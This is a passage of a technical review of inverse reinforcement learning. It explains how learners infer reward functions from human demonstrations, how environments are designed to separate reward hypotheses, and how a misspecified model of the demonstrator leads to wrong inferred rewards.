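# Human Demonstrator Error in Unfamiliar Environments Designed to Reveal Rewards

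## Learning what a person wants from what the person does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an algorithm called the learner infers the reward function from the behaviour of a person, called the demonstrator.

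Machine learning researchers began working on this problem with Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists were already doing something very similar, inferring preferences from sequences of choices, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inferring reward functions is useful because they are hard to write by hand. Nobody has a good formula for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg, for example. A learner could instead copy the demonstrator's actions, but these fit only the place where the demonstrator performed them, whereas a reward can, at least in principle, be used somewhere new. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips by real people, and the resulting recommendations improved its measure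 of route quality by 16 to 24%.

### One small grid

Suppose a person stands in the bottom-left corner of a room divided into a three-by-three grid of squares. A coffee machine is in the top-left corner, a sofa in the bottom-right and a window in the top-right. On each move, the person steps one square up, down, left or right.

The squares are the states and the steps are the actions. The dynamics are the rules by which actions change the state. Here every step lands where the person aims it, but on a wet floor one step in ten might slide sideways. States, actions and dynamics form a Markov decision process (MDP) when combined with a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. In this vocabulary, an environment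 is an MDP without its reward function.

Suppose the person wants coffee. Reaching the machine pays 10, nothing else pays anything, the walk ends on arrival, and γ is 0.9. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = (expected reward of this move) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

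From the starting corner, going up reaches the coffee on the second move, for a value of 10 × 0.9 = 9. Going right delays the coffee until the fourth move, which lowers the value to 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so a person who wants the coffee and makes no mistakes always goes up.

### From one action to a belief

Real people are not perfect, so the learner needs a human model, an assumption about how likely each action is given a reward function and an environment. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational rule:

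P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person in state s. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the demonstrator picks only the best ones. In the room, the coffee-seeker goes up with probability 0.85 when β = 1, 0.54 when β = 0.1 (barely better than chance), and above 0.999 when β = 5. These numbers depend on the units of reward; doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. The learner usually has to assume or estimate β, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues from theory and experiments that overestimating it is especially harmful.

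The exponential form of the Boltzmann rule has at least two quite different justifications. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the rule for a person who settles for good enough. Of all the ways of choosing whose average reward is within a given margin of the best, the Boltzmann rule is the most random, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. The economists' derivation, which Rawat and Rust set out, assumes a person who always takes the best action but has passing private tastes that the observer cannot see. If those tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the observer sees exactly the Boltzmann frequencies. The same formula therefore fits both a person who makes mistakes and a person whose reasons are partly hidden.

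Neither derivation accounts for a person who is wrong about how the environment works. The learner normally computes Q from the true dynamics, which assumes that the demonstrator knows them. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust list it among the strong assumptions.

With a human model in hand, the inference is Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first put it in this form in 2007 (they write α for β):

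P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

Suppose the learner has two candidate reward functions, one in which the coffee gives a reward of 10 and one in which the sofa does, and initially assigns them equal probability. It then observes one step, with β = 1.

| Reward function | Value of going up | Value of going right | Probability of going up | Belief after seeing "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee pays 10 | 9 | 7.29 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
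| Sofa pays 10 | 7.29 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

One step up has raised the learner's belief in the coffee hypothesis from 50% to 85%. The learner combines steps by multiplying their likelihoods under each hypothesis. A second step up has a probability of 0.77 under the coffee hypothesis and only 0.10 under the sofa hypothesis, so it would raise that belief to about 98%.

To justify that multiplication, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and is not exploring. They also assume a stationary policy, meaning that the person behaves the same way in a given state regardless of what happened before. Someone finding their way around an unfamiliar building violates both assumptions. The Boltzmann rule alone does not fix this. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the rule captures a failure to optimise and is not a model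 of learning or exploration. To cover a demonstrator who is still learning, that paper has to add the assumption that the demonstrator's estimates of value approach the true ones over time.

### What one environment leaves open

A third hypothesis is that the coffee and the window each give a reward of 10, and the person is happy with either. The window is four moves from the start and the coffee is two, so this person also goes up for coffee. At the starting corner and one square up, each action has the same value under "coffee only" as under "coffee or window". By Bayes' rule, seeing this walk therefore doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses, however many times the person repeats it.

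A demonstrator who occasionally strays along the bottom row would help a little here, because some squares there are ones where the two hypotheses predict different steps. The learner finds out nothing about the window from a flawless demonstrator, who never reaches those squares.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) gives the standard example of the problem. A simulated expert avoids lava and walks through a maze to the nearest of three goal squares. In a fixed maze, the expert visits the same goal every time, so no amount of data reveals the other two. When the researchers changed the maze between demonstrations, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava within three rounds.

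*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two kinds of ambiguity about rewards. Adding the same constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, creates representational ambiguity. This is harmless, because an agent that maximises reward acts the same whether the observer counts in dollars or cents. The paper also classes the all-zero reward function as representational, since it makes any behaviour optimal and no observation can rule it out. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in this environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

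In one example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at a second square y that happens to lie on a shortest path. Moving the walls reveals that y does have a reward. In another layout, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which sets a lower bound on y's reward relative to x's. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, choosing a reward 4 steps away over one 11 steps away means that y's reward is at least 0.9⁷ times x's, or roughly half.

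The ambiguity extends beyond hidden goals. Any reward function can be altered without changing the behaviour it produces, by assigning an arbitrary number h to every state and adding γh(next state) − h(present state) to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount factor. When the discounted rewards are summed along any path, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, which the demonstrator's actions cannot change. Rawat and Rust show that, with no prior restriction on rewards, a learner can narrow the reward function down only to the family of functions related in this way, even when given the dynamics, the discount factor and the demonstrator's exact probability of every action.

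One reward function in the family sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. It fits the data perfectly, but it describes the demonstrator's habits rather than the goal. In the usual version of the theory, where an agent also allows for its own future noise, an agent with this reward function will repeat the old action frequencies under any dynamics, whether or not they lead to coffee. Fit to the data therefore cannot show which reward function is right, because the functions in the family lead to different behavior only when the dynamics change, which is when a reward function would be useful.

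A reward function is identifiable if unlimited observation would single it out, up to differences that do not matter for behaviour. Observing an agent in one environment is generally not enough for this, but observing it in two can be. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching the same agent under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics determines the reward up to an additive constant. This is a reason to use a designed environment, one chosen or built so that competing reward hypotheses predict different behaviour, and algorithms can now make that choice. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that changing the environment is often easy, while each demonstration takes up a skilled person's time. A robotics laboratory can alter the mass or friction of an object in moments,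 and a driving simulator can alter the road. Their main guarantees assume that the expert follows the Boltzmann-type model exactly, with a β the learner knows. If the expert falls short of that, there is an extra error proportional to the shortfall.

An AI system trained where several goals fit the data may pursue the wrong one competently when conditions change, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse whose cheese is nearly always in the same corner of a maze. Going to the corner earns almost as much in training as going to the cheese, but this no longer holds when the cheese is moved. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained simulated maze agents through more than 100 different sequences.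 They found that the agents mostly kept coherent preferences outside training, but that salient features and earlier goals had shaped those preferences, not just the latest goal.

In the nine-square room, the learner could address the window problem by walling off the coffee machine and seeing whether the person heads for the window. Other changes would better distinguish someone who wants coffee from someone who wants the sofa. For example, the learner could install a moving walkway that carries anyone who steps up from the starting corner straight to the sofa. Among people who know about the walkway, coffee-seekers should usually go right and sofa-seekers should usually go up. But if nobody has explained the walkway, a person who wants coffee may go up as usual and end up at the sofa. A learner that starts from even odds, keeps β at 1 and assumes the person understood the walkway will then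 assign a probability of about 69% to the sofa. In the old room, the same step by the same person led it to assign 85% to the coffee. What happens to the inferred reward when the person does not understand the environment meant to settle the ambiguity?

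## How environments are chosen to separate reward hypotheses

How much harm a demonstrator's misunderstanding does depends partly on how the learner picked the environment. Researchers have proposed several rules that a person or algorithm can use to decide, for example, whether a moving walkway is a more useful change than a wall or a wet floor.

### Environments as questions

Amin and Singh first assume that the experimenter can set any dynamics, even physically impossible ones, and can see what the demonstrator would do in every state. Their algorithm starts by pairing up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the demonstrator in place and the other leads to the partner state, so someone who stays at the coffee machine when they could move to the sofa reveals that the coffee machine is worth at least as much to them. One environment can hold many such pairs, so each experiment halves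 the number of candidates for the best state, as in a knockout tournament. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

The algorithm then compares every other state with the best and worst states. The demonstrator can either stay put or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best one. Suppose each move spent at the coffee machine gives a reward of 10, each move at the window gives 6 and each move in an empty corner gives 0. When α is 0.5, the gamble is worth 5 per move, so a demonstrator at the window stays there, and the learner concludes that the window is worth at least 5. When α is 0.25, the gamble is worth 7.5, so the demonstrator takes it, and the learner concludes that the window is worth between 5 and 7.5. Each further gamble halves the range, and the experimenter can run this search in all the states at once.

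The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerable error on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. For a thousand states and an error of one in a thousand, about thirty environments would be enough to remove all of the experimental ambiguity, leaving only representational ambiguity, which is harmless.

The binary search is efficient, but it never returns to a half it has discarded, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true value. If the demonstrator misjudges the odds and takes the first gamble, the learner discards every value above 5 for the window, including the correct value of 6.

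A learner can also vary the task's rewards instead of the dynamics. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into a part the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers, and a known part that belongs to the task, such as a bonus for parking. The learner changes only the task bonuses and keeps the same environment, in which the demonstrator either stays in a state or moves to a fixed reference state. The number of demonstrations it needs to estimate the person's part of the reward to within ε grows with log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states. If the learner cannot choose the tasks, the number of times it misjudges what the person would do grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to the number of states.

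Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to assume that a learner can set any dynamics. For a learner with a fixed set of environments, they propose a greedy rule. The learner finds the least informative behavior the demonstrator could show in each environment, then picks the environment where that behavior would rule out the largest volume of reward functions. They tested this on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. With any single maze, the largest error was above 5.

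### When two environments are enough

Some pairs of environments settle the matter and others don't. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for demonstrators who follow the Boltzmann-type model. In one environment, the learner can recover the reward only up to an arbitrary number h for each state. Two environments bring two sets of such numbers, 2|S| unknowns in all, where |S| is the number of states. But the reward is the same in both, and this ties the unknowns together. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

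rank [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ], stacked over all actions a, equals 2|S| − 1

T¹ₐ is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under action a in environment 1, T²ₐ is the same for environment 2, γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, and I is the identity matrix. The missing 1 corresponds to the constant that cannot be determined from behaviour.

The environments can be quite similar. For example, two environments that each have two rooms and two actions, "stay" and "switch", pass the test if switching always works in one and sometimes fails in the other. All the information then comes from how the demonstrator's choices change in response to the failures.

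Rolland and colleagues also prove that some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments are used. If part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does, the learner can't fully identify a reward that may depend on it. A person may love sunshine, but their actions don't show it because they can't affect the weather. This ambiguity is harmless as long as no one can control the weather.

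### Looking for the largest regret

Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments by asking where the learner's present beliefs would serve it worst. Their algorithm for small problems, ED-BIRL (environment design for Bayesian IRL), repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the current belief.
2. Find the environment in which the best single policy has the highest expected regret across that sample.
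3. Watch the demonstrator act in that environment.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule, using the demonstrations from every environment so far.

A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. Its regret is the reward it gives up compared with the best policy for the true reward function. The learner doesn't know that function, so it averages over its belief P:

max over T of min over π of E[ V*(R, T) − V^π(R, T) ], with R drawn from P

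T is the dynamics of a candidate environment. V*(R, T) is the highest expected return possible there if the reward function is R, and V^π(R, T) is the expected return of policy π. The inner minimum finds the policy with the smallest average gap between these two values across the sampled reward functions, which is the optimal policy for the average of those functions. The outer maximum finds the environment where this smallest gap is largest. This objective is called maximin Bayesian regret.

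Suppose the learner considers "only the coffee pays 10" and "only the sofa pays 10" equally likely, with γ at 0.9 as before, and can choose among three environments. The first is a corridor that leads past the coffee to the sofa. Walking down it is the best policy under either hypothesis, so the regret is zero. The second is a sealed room from which nobody can reach the coffee or the sofa. The regret is again zero, because no policy earns anything. The third is a hall with two doors that lock behind whoever goes through them, with the coffee two moves away through the left door and the sofa two moves away through the right. Going through either door earns 9 under one hypothesis and nothing under the other, so the learner picks the hall because its expected regret, 4.5, is the highest of the three.

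If the highest regret on the menu falls to zero, the learner can stop. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the average reward function then yields an optimal policy in every environment on the menu, even if some uncertainty about rewards remains. The learner therefore doesn't use demonstrations to find the rewards of squares that no sensible route would cross.

With two trajectories per maze, this rule found all three goals in the lava task described earlier. Random mazes, which had an obstacle on each square with probability 0.3, did not reveal all three. Some completely enclosed the demonstrator and so yielded no information. Even when the researchers kept obstacles away from the demonstrator's starting area in another version of the task, eight rounds of random mazes failed to reveal all three goals.

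ED-BIRL is too slow for large or continuous problems, so the researchers built ED-AIRL for these. It is based on adversarial IRL, in which one network learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from an imitator's and the learner extracts a reward function from that network. Adversarial IRL gives no probability distribution over rewards, so ED-AIRL builds one by estimating a reward function from each past environment separately and treating these estimates as equally likely. It then looks for the environment where the policy from its joint estimate does worst according to the separate estimates.

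The researchers tested ED-AIRL on a continuous maze and on simulated robots that hop, run or swim under altered gravity and body shapes. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations. The scores below are averages over environments in which the learner had never seen the demonstrator. A random policy scores 0, and the demonstrator's level is 100.

| Source of demonstrations | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
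|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments with high regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One fixed environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

In the continuous maze, the advantage was similar on the mazes available for demonstrations, where the three methods scored 68, 52 and 33. For the hopping and running robots, however, random environments did about as well as designed ones, and most of the benefit seems to have come from using varied environments. In the swimming task, copying the demonstrator's actions scored 130, well above any learned reward function.

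### Looking for information instead

Useful environments can be identified by information gain as well as by high regret, and Villin and colleagues use a rule based on information gain. Their learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough reward estimate. It then estimates, for each environment, how much the demonstrator's behaviour would change if the reward changed in ways that past demonstrations have left uncertain, and picks the one with the largest change.

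On a set of 100 random mazes, a version of the information rule that skipped the initial cycling needed 20 simulated demonstrations to do as well as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The researchers also compared the information rule with the regret rule on randomly generated problems, measuring the worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments. When the available environments varied unevenly, the loss was 0.126 for the information rule, 0.165 for the regret rule and 0.196 for taking environments in turn. When each environment differed about equally from the rest, the three losses were nearly equal.

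The information rule often selected unsolvable mazes. If walls seal off every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a demonstrator who follows the model wanders at random, and the learner infers that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. This inference is valid for the simulated demonstrator, who knows at once that the goals are out of reach. A person might spend a while trying to get to them, and the learner could mistake this for a preference for the squares next to the walls.

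### Choosing the kind of feedback as well

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher who knows the reward function and wants to convey it efficiently, using demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, emergency stops or corrections to a robot's trajectory. Each piece of feedback amounts to one or more inequalities of the form "this trajectory is worth at least as much as that one". In their method, hierarchical set cover optimal teaching (HSCOT), the teacher lists every distinct inequality that the training environments could yield. It then adds environments one at a time, each time choosing the one that covers the most remaining inequalities, and afterwards picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

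Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback of every type in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous whenever a second environment offers trade-offs that the first cannot. In their simulated grid worlds, HSCOT conveyed reward functions that led to zero regret in held-out layouts, whichever type of feedback the teacher used. With demonstrations, it needed only 4.3 environments on average. Choosing feedback at random with the same budget left substantial regret.

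With five queries, demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than any other type of feedback, because a demonstration compares the chosen action with every alternative at each state it visits. Comparisons did better when queries were unlimited, since they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones.

These results take β to infinity, which turns every inequality into a hard constraint. The amount of information in a demonstration is then also a risk, because a person who takes a wrong turn supplies several false inequalities at once, and any one of them can permanently exclude the true reward function. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

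### What the methods assume about the demonstrator

All of these methods hold the reward function fixed while the environment changes, and in all of the experiments above the demonstrator was simulated. The methods also share four assumptions about how the demonstrator acts:

- The demonstrator knows the dynamics of each new environment from the first step. When the learner interprets a move in the third maze, it uses Q-values for the third maze, whatever the demonstrator may have come to expect from the first two.
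- The demonstrator plans all the way to the end. Those Q-values take for granted the best possible behaviour at every later step, however long the route.
- β is the same everywhere. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that ED-BIRL can estimate β from the data, but it would still be one number for all the mazes. Villin and colleagues mostly treat it as known, and Amin and Singh's demonstrator never makes a mistake.
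- The demonstrator isn't trying to teach. The probability of an action depends only on its value for the task, whereas *Showing versus Doing* models a teacher's demonstrations as communicative acts that signal the reward. Even in HSCOT, where the teacher picks environments for their informativeness, the demonstrations themselves are simply optimal behaviour.

Kleine Buening and colleagues write that the designed environments with the highest regret are "in general solvable for the expert", because hopeless environments have a regret close to zero. The sealed room illustrates why this is usually right, but it isn't guaranteed, since the learner computes regret from its own beliefs. A learner that had wrongly ruled out coffee as the goal might pick a room where the demonstrator can choose between the sofa and the window but has no route to the coffee.

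Even where solvability holds, it guarantees only that some policy reaches the goal, not that the person can find it. The regret formula depends on the true dynamics and the learner's beliefs about rewards, but not on the person's beliefs. So the hall with two locking doors has an expected regret of 4.5 whether or not the person knows which door leads to the coffee.

A person who wants coffee but doesn't know that the doors lock may well go through the wrong one. With β at 1, the learner's probability that the person wants the sofa then jumps from 50% to 99.99%. A wrong first step in the original nine-square room would have raised it only to 85%. The hall is informative because a coffee-seeker who understood the locking doors would almost never choose the wrong one, but for the same reason the learner gives almost no weight to the possibility that the choice was a mistake.

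More data would not necessarily help. In the earlier example of two rooms where switching sometimes fails in one environment, a person who never notices the failures might take each action with the same frequency in both environments. A learner that assumes the person knows about the failures must find a reward function that explains those frequencies in both. The reward function built from the logarithms of the action frequencies does so, and because this pair of environments passes the rank test, any other reward function that does so differs from it only by a constant. With enough demonstrations, the learner's model would fit the data perfectly, and the learner would become certain that the person's habits are what the person wants.

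## How a wrong model of the person becomes a wrong reward

One might expect a learner that misreads a single step to recover after seeing many more. Whether it does depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a set of predicted probabilities q fits the frequencies p with which people really act:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The sum is over the possible actions. The divergence is zero when the predictions match the frequencies, and it grows without limit as the predicted probability of an action people do take approaches zero.

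Because the learner multiplies likelihoods, the logarithm of the odds between two reward functions is a sum with one term for each action. By the law of large numbers, the average term settles down as observations accumulate. After n actions, the odds of R₁ against R₂ are roughly

(prior odds) × exp( n × [ D(real ‖ R₂) − D(real ‖ R₁) ] )

Here D(real ‖ R) is the divergence between the real behaviour and what the human model predicts for R, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The learner therefore becomes certain of whichever reward function has the smallest divergence. If the human model is correct, this is the true reward function or one that predicts the same behaviour, but it may be neither if the model is wrong.

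Suppose many visitors each take one first step in the room with the hidden walkway. They all want coffee but don't know about the walkway, so 85% of them go up, as they would in the ordinary room. The learner wrongly assumes they know about the walkway, so it predicts that only 33% of coffee-seekers will go up, compared with 73% of sofa-seekers. The divergence between the visitors' actual behaviour and the learner's predictions is 0.58 under the coffee hypothesis and 0.04 under the sofa hypothesis. After one step up, the learner assigned 69% probability to the sofa. After ten visitors it will typically assign more than 99%, and after twenty about 99.998%.

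Letting the learner estimate β makes the error worse. No value of β would make a coffee-seeker who knew about the walkway go up more than half the time, but a sofa-seeker with a β of 1.71 would go up exactly as often as these visitors do. The learner therefore fits the data perfectly with the wrong reward, and the error can't be detected from the data.

Data from another environment can help, because a single reward function must fit all the data. With β back at 1, each visitor to the ordinary room moves the log-odds towards coffee by 1.19 on average, while each visitor to the walkway room moves them towards the sofa by 0.54. The learner will get the answer right in the long run unless it watches more than about two people on the walkway for each person in the ordinary room, and it controls this ratio if it picks its own environments.

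### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the mistake

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a learner cannot correct a wrong model of the person by inferring that model and the reward from the same behaviour, unless it has outside assumptions. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The learner sees only the policy, but the paper assumes it knows the policy perfectly, which is more than a real learner would know.

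Armstrong and Mindermann start from the fact that every reward function fits every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. Someone who steps onto the walkway might want coffee, want the sofa or hate both. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the learner does on the person's behalf, its regret would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function it can't exclude. Observing the person in more environments may not help, since a planner can go wrong differently in each one. These results are true, but they allow for many planners that nobody would take seriously. The natural reply is that the learner should prefer simple explanations.

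Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They show that some absurd explanations are very short by this measure. One is that the person wants nothing and follows the policy by rote. Another is that the person's only desire, at every moment, is to do whatever the policy prescribes. A short program can build either explanation from the policy, and any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy. So the absurd explanations can't be much longer than the shortest one that fits.

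That step holds for any reasonable programming language, but "not much longer" still allows the true explanation to be the shortest, in which case a learner that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would favour it. The argument therefore also requires the true explanation to be well above the minimum length, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. They note that a full account of a person would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what the person will pay for wine, and how far it shifts what they will pay for chocolate. They also note that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate desires from mistakes.

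These are good reasons to think that the true explanation is long, but weaker reasons to think that a shorter one would account for the same behaviour, because human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that acts like a person might well contain something like desires and a flawed way of pursuing them.

This objection does not affect another part of the argument. Suppose the true explanation is changed by reversing both the reward function and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The new explanation describes a person who wants to avoid coffee but fails so consistently that they keep getting some. It predicts the same behaviour as the true explanation and is only a few bits longer, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes the two. The learner could rule it out by assuming that people do better than chance at getting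 what they want, but that assumption does not come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative.

One of their examples shows how this affects designed environments. Alice is playing poker, holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have concluded that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Turning Bob's cards face up would show an observer which motive she has, but only if the observer assumes that she reads the cards correctly and acts on what she sees.

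We don't know how many assumptions a learner would need. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of biases are enough for an algorithm to make sense of everything people have written about preferences. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so much machinery in the brain that labels in one area are of little help in another. Most reward learners avoid the question by fixing the planner in advance, usually as Boltzmann-rational. The impossibility result then no longer applies, and the practical question is how wrong the fixed planner can be.

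### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which real demonstrators would lead a learner to an acceptable reward function even when its model of the human is wrong. The learner has unlimited data from one environment and finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its model of the human were true. By the lenient standard, this reward is acceptable if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The strict standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

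Under the lenient standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates any demonstrator who takes the best actions most often in every state. For example, it tolerates someone with three options who takes the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, whatever the reasons for the errors. Under the strict standard, it tolerates only a wrong β. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error under either standard.

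When demonstrators are clumsy, the best action is usually still the most common one, but it may not be when they share a misunderstanding. On the walkway, the best first step for someone seeking coffee is to the right, but 85% of the visitors go up.

A learner that is free to rescale rewards can compensate for a wrong β, but not if the person's β is high in familiar rooms and low in unfamiliar ones, because a single reward function has only one scale. The result also doesn't cover a learner with little data, which can still become overconfident.

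Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models tolerates wrong dynamics or a wrong discount factor. In 2022 they presumed that a small error of this kind would still lead to a similar reward function, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they show that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies alike and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. The standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the dynamics.

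The wet floor, where one step in ten slides, shows how this can happen. Suppose rewards can depend on where a step lands, and a reward function might include a bonus of 100 for landing well and a penalty of 900 for sliding. These terms average to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, so a learner with the correct dynamics can't tell whether the person's reward function contains them. If it does, and the person believes 11% of steps slide, each step on the wet floor seems 10 points worse to them, which is as much as the coffee is worth. They will avoid the floor, and the learner will look for some other reason why they avoid it. With larger terms, a smaller error in the person's belief would have the same effect.

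Probably few people have preferences with such enormous parts that cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidate reward functions might remove the worst cases, as long as the true one remains a candidate. They point out in their earlier paper that a wrong discount factor does no harm if only a single transition carries any reward.

They also prove that no human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee that a small change in behaviour leads to a small change in the inferred reward. A person who likes coffee very slightly and a person who dislikes it very slightly both act almost at random, so a tiny error is enough to make the learner mistake one for the other. Observing people in two environments does not necessarily fix this, even when the two environments pass the rank test described earlier. If the environments are nearly alike, the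 learner must infer the reward from a slight difference in behaviour between them, and a slight misunderstanding of the person can cause an error as large as that difference.

### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a more hopeful analysis in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but their first result is negative. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the human model, measured by KL divergence in every state, but the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is still more than half the largest possible value. If the parameters can be arbitrarily large, so can the error.

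The construction makes the demonstrator overvalue exactly the actions that appear in the data. In one example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1 and generally prefers low numbers, but greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. If the only observation falls in that interval, the learner infers a preference for high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the overvalued actions have to match the ones in the data.

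They then prove that under two conditions the error is bounded in proportion to the divergence:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence of real behaviour from the human model)

θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. The divergence is an average over the states the demonstrator visits, computed for the true reward. One condition is that a single value of the parameters fits the data best under the true human model. The other is strong log-concavity: if one plots the logarithm of any action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. This has to hold for the person's real behaviour as well as for the human model.

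Environment design can help with the uniqueness condition, because its purpose is to rule out rival reward functions. Log-concavity is more of a problem. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in a three-by-three grid, where going up leads to a choice of two rewards, θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so its probability falls and then rises again as θ increases. The same can happen in any maze where one corridor leads to several goals.

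The hall with two locking doors avoids this problem, because each door commits the person to one goal. But the guarantee can still be weak if the learner is inferring the difference between the two rewards and that difference may lie anywhere from −10 to 10. Near either end of this range, a Boltzmann-rational person with β at 1 chooses the better door so reliably that a change in the difference hardly affects the probability. As a result, c is about 0.0001 and the multiplier 2/c is about 20,000, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless even though such reliable choices make the hall informative. The condition fails completely for a person who doesn't know what is behind either door and picks one at random.

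For false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence itself by

2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. Δ is the largest total difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities the person believes and the real ones. With four actions, rewards up to 10 and γ at 0.9, the divergence can be as much as 8,000 times Δ. The bound is reassuring about minute errors, but for someone who doesn't know about the walkway, Δ has its maximum value of 2.

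Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because a very small reward function and its exact negative have nearly the same parameters but rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. They also think a unique best-fitting reward function is rare in practice. Hong and colleagues call the assumption that one exists strong, and they acknowledge that better measures of distance exist.

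Their experiments gave better results than the worst cases would suggest. In simulated mazes where 30% of moves went astray, they varied how much the demonstrators overestimated their control, and the reward error rose gradually with the divergence. They also asked ten people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, used it as the demonstrator, and had a learner infer where the pad was. The learner's estimate improved steadily as they moved its human model from near-optimal play towards the imitated play.

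This is some of the only evidence in this area from real people, but it is limited. The learner had to infer a single number, and every change to the human model brought it directly closer to the truth. The experiment did not include models equally close to the players' behaviour but wrong in some other direction.

### Mistakes that carry information

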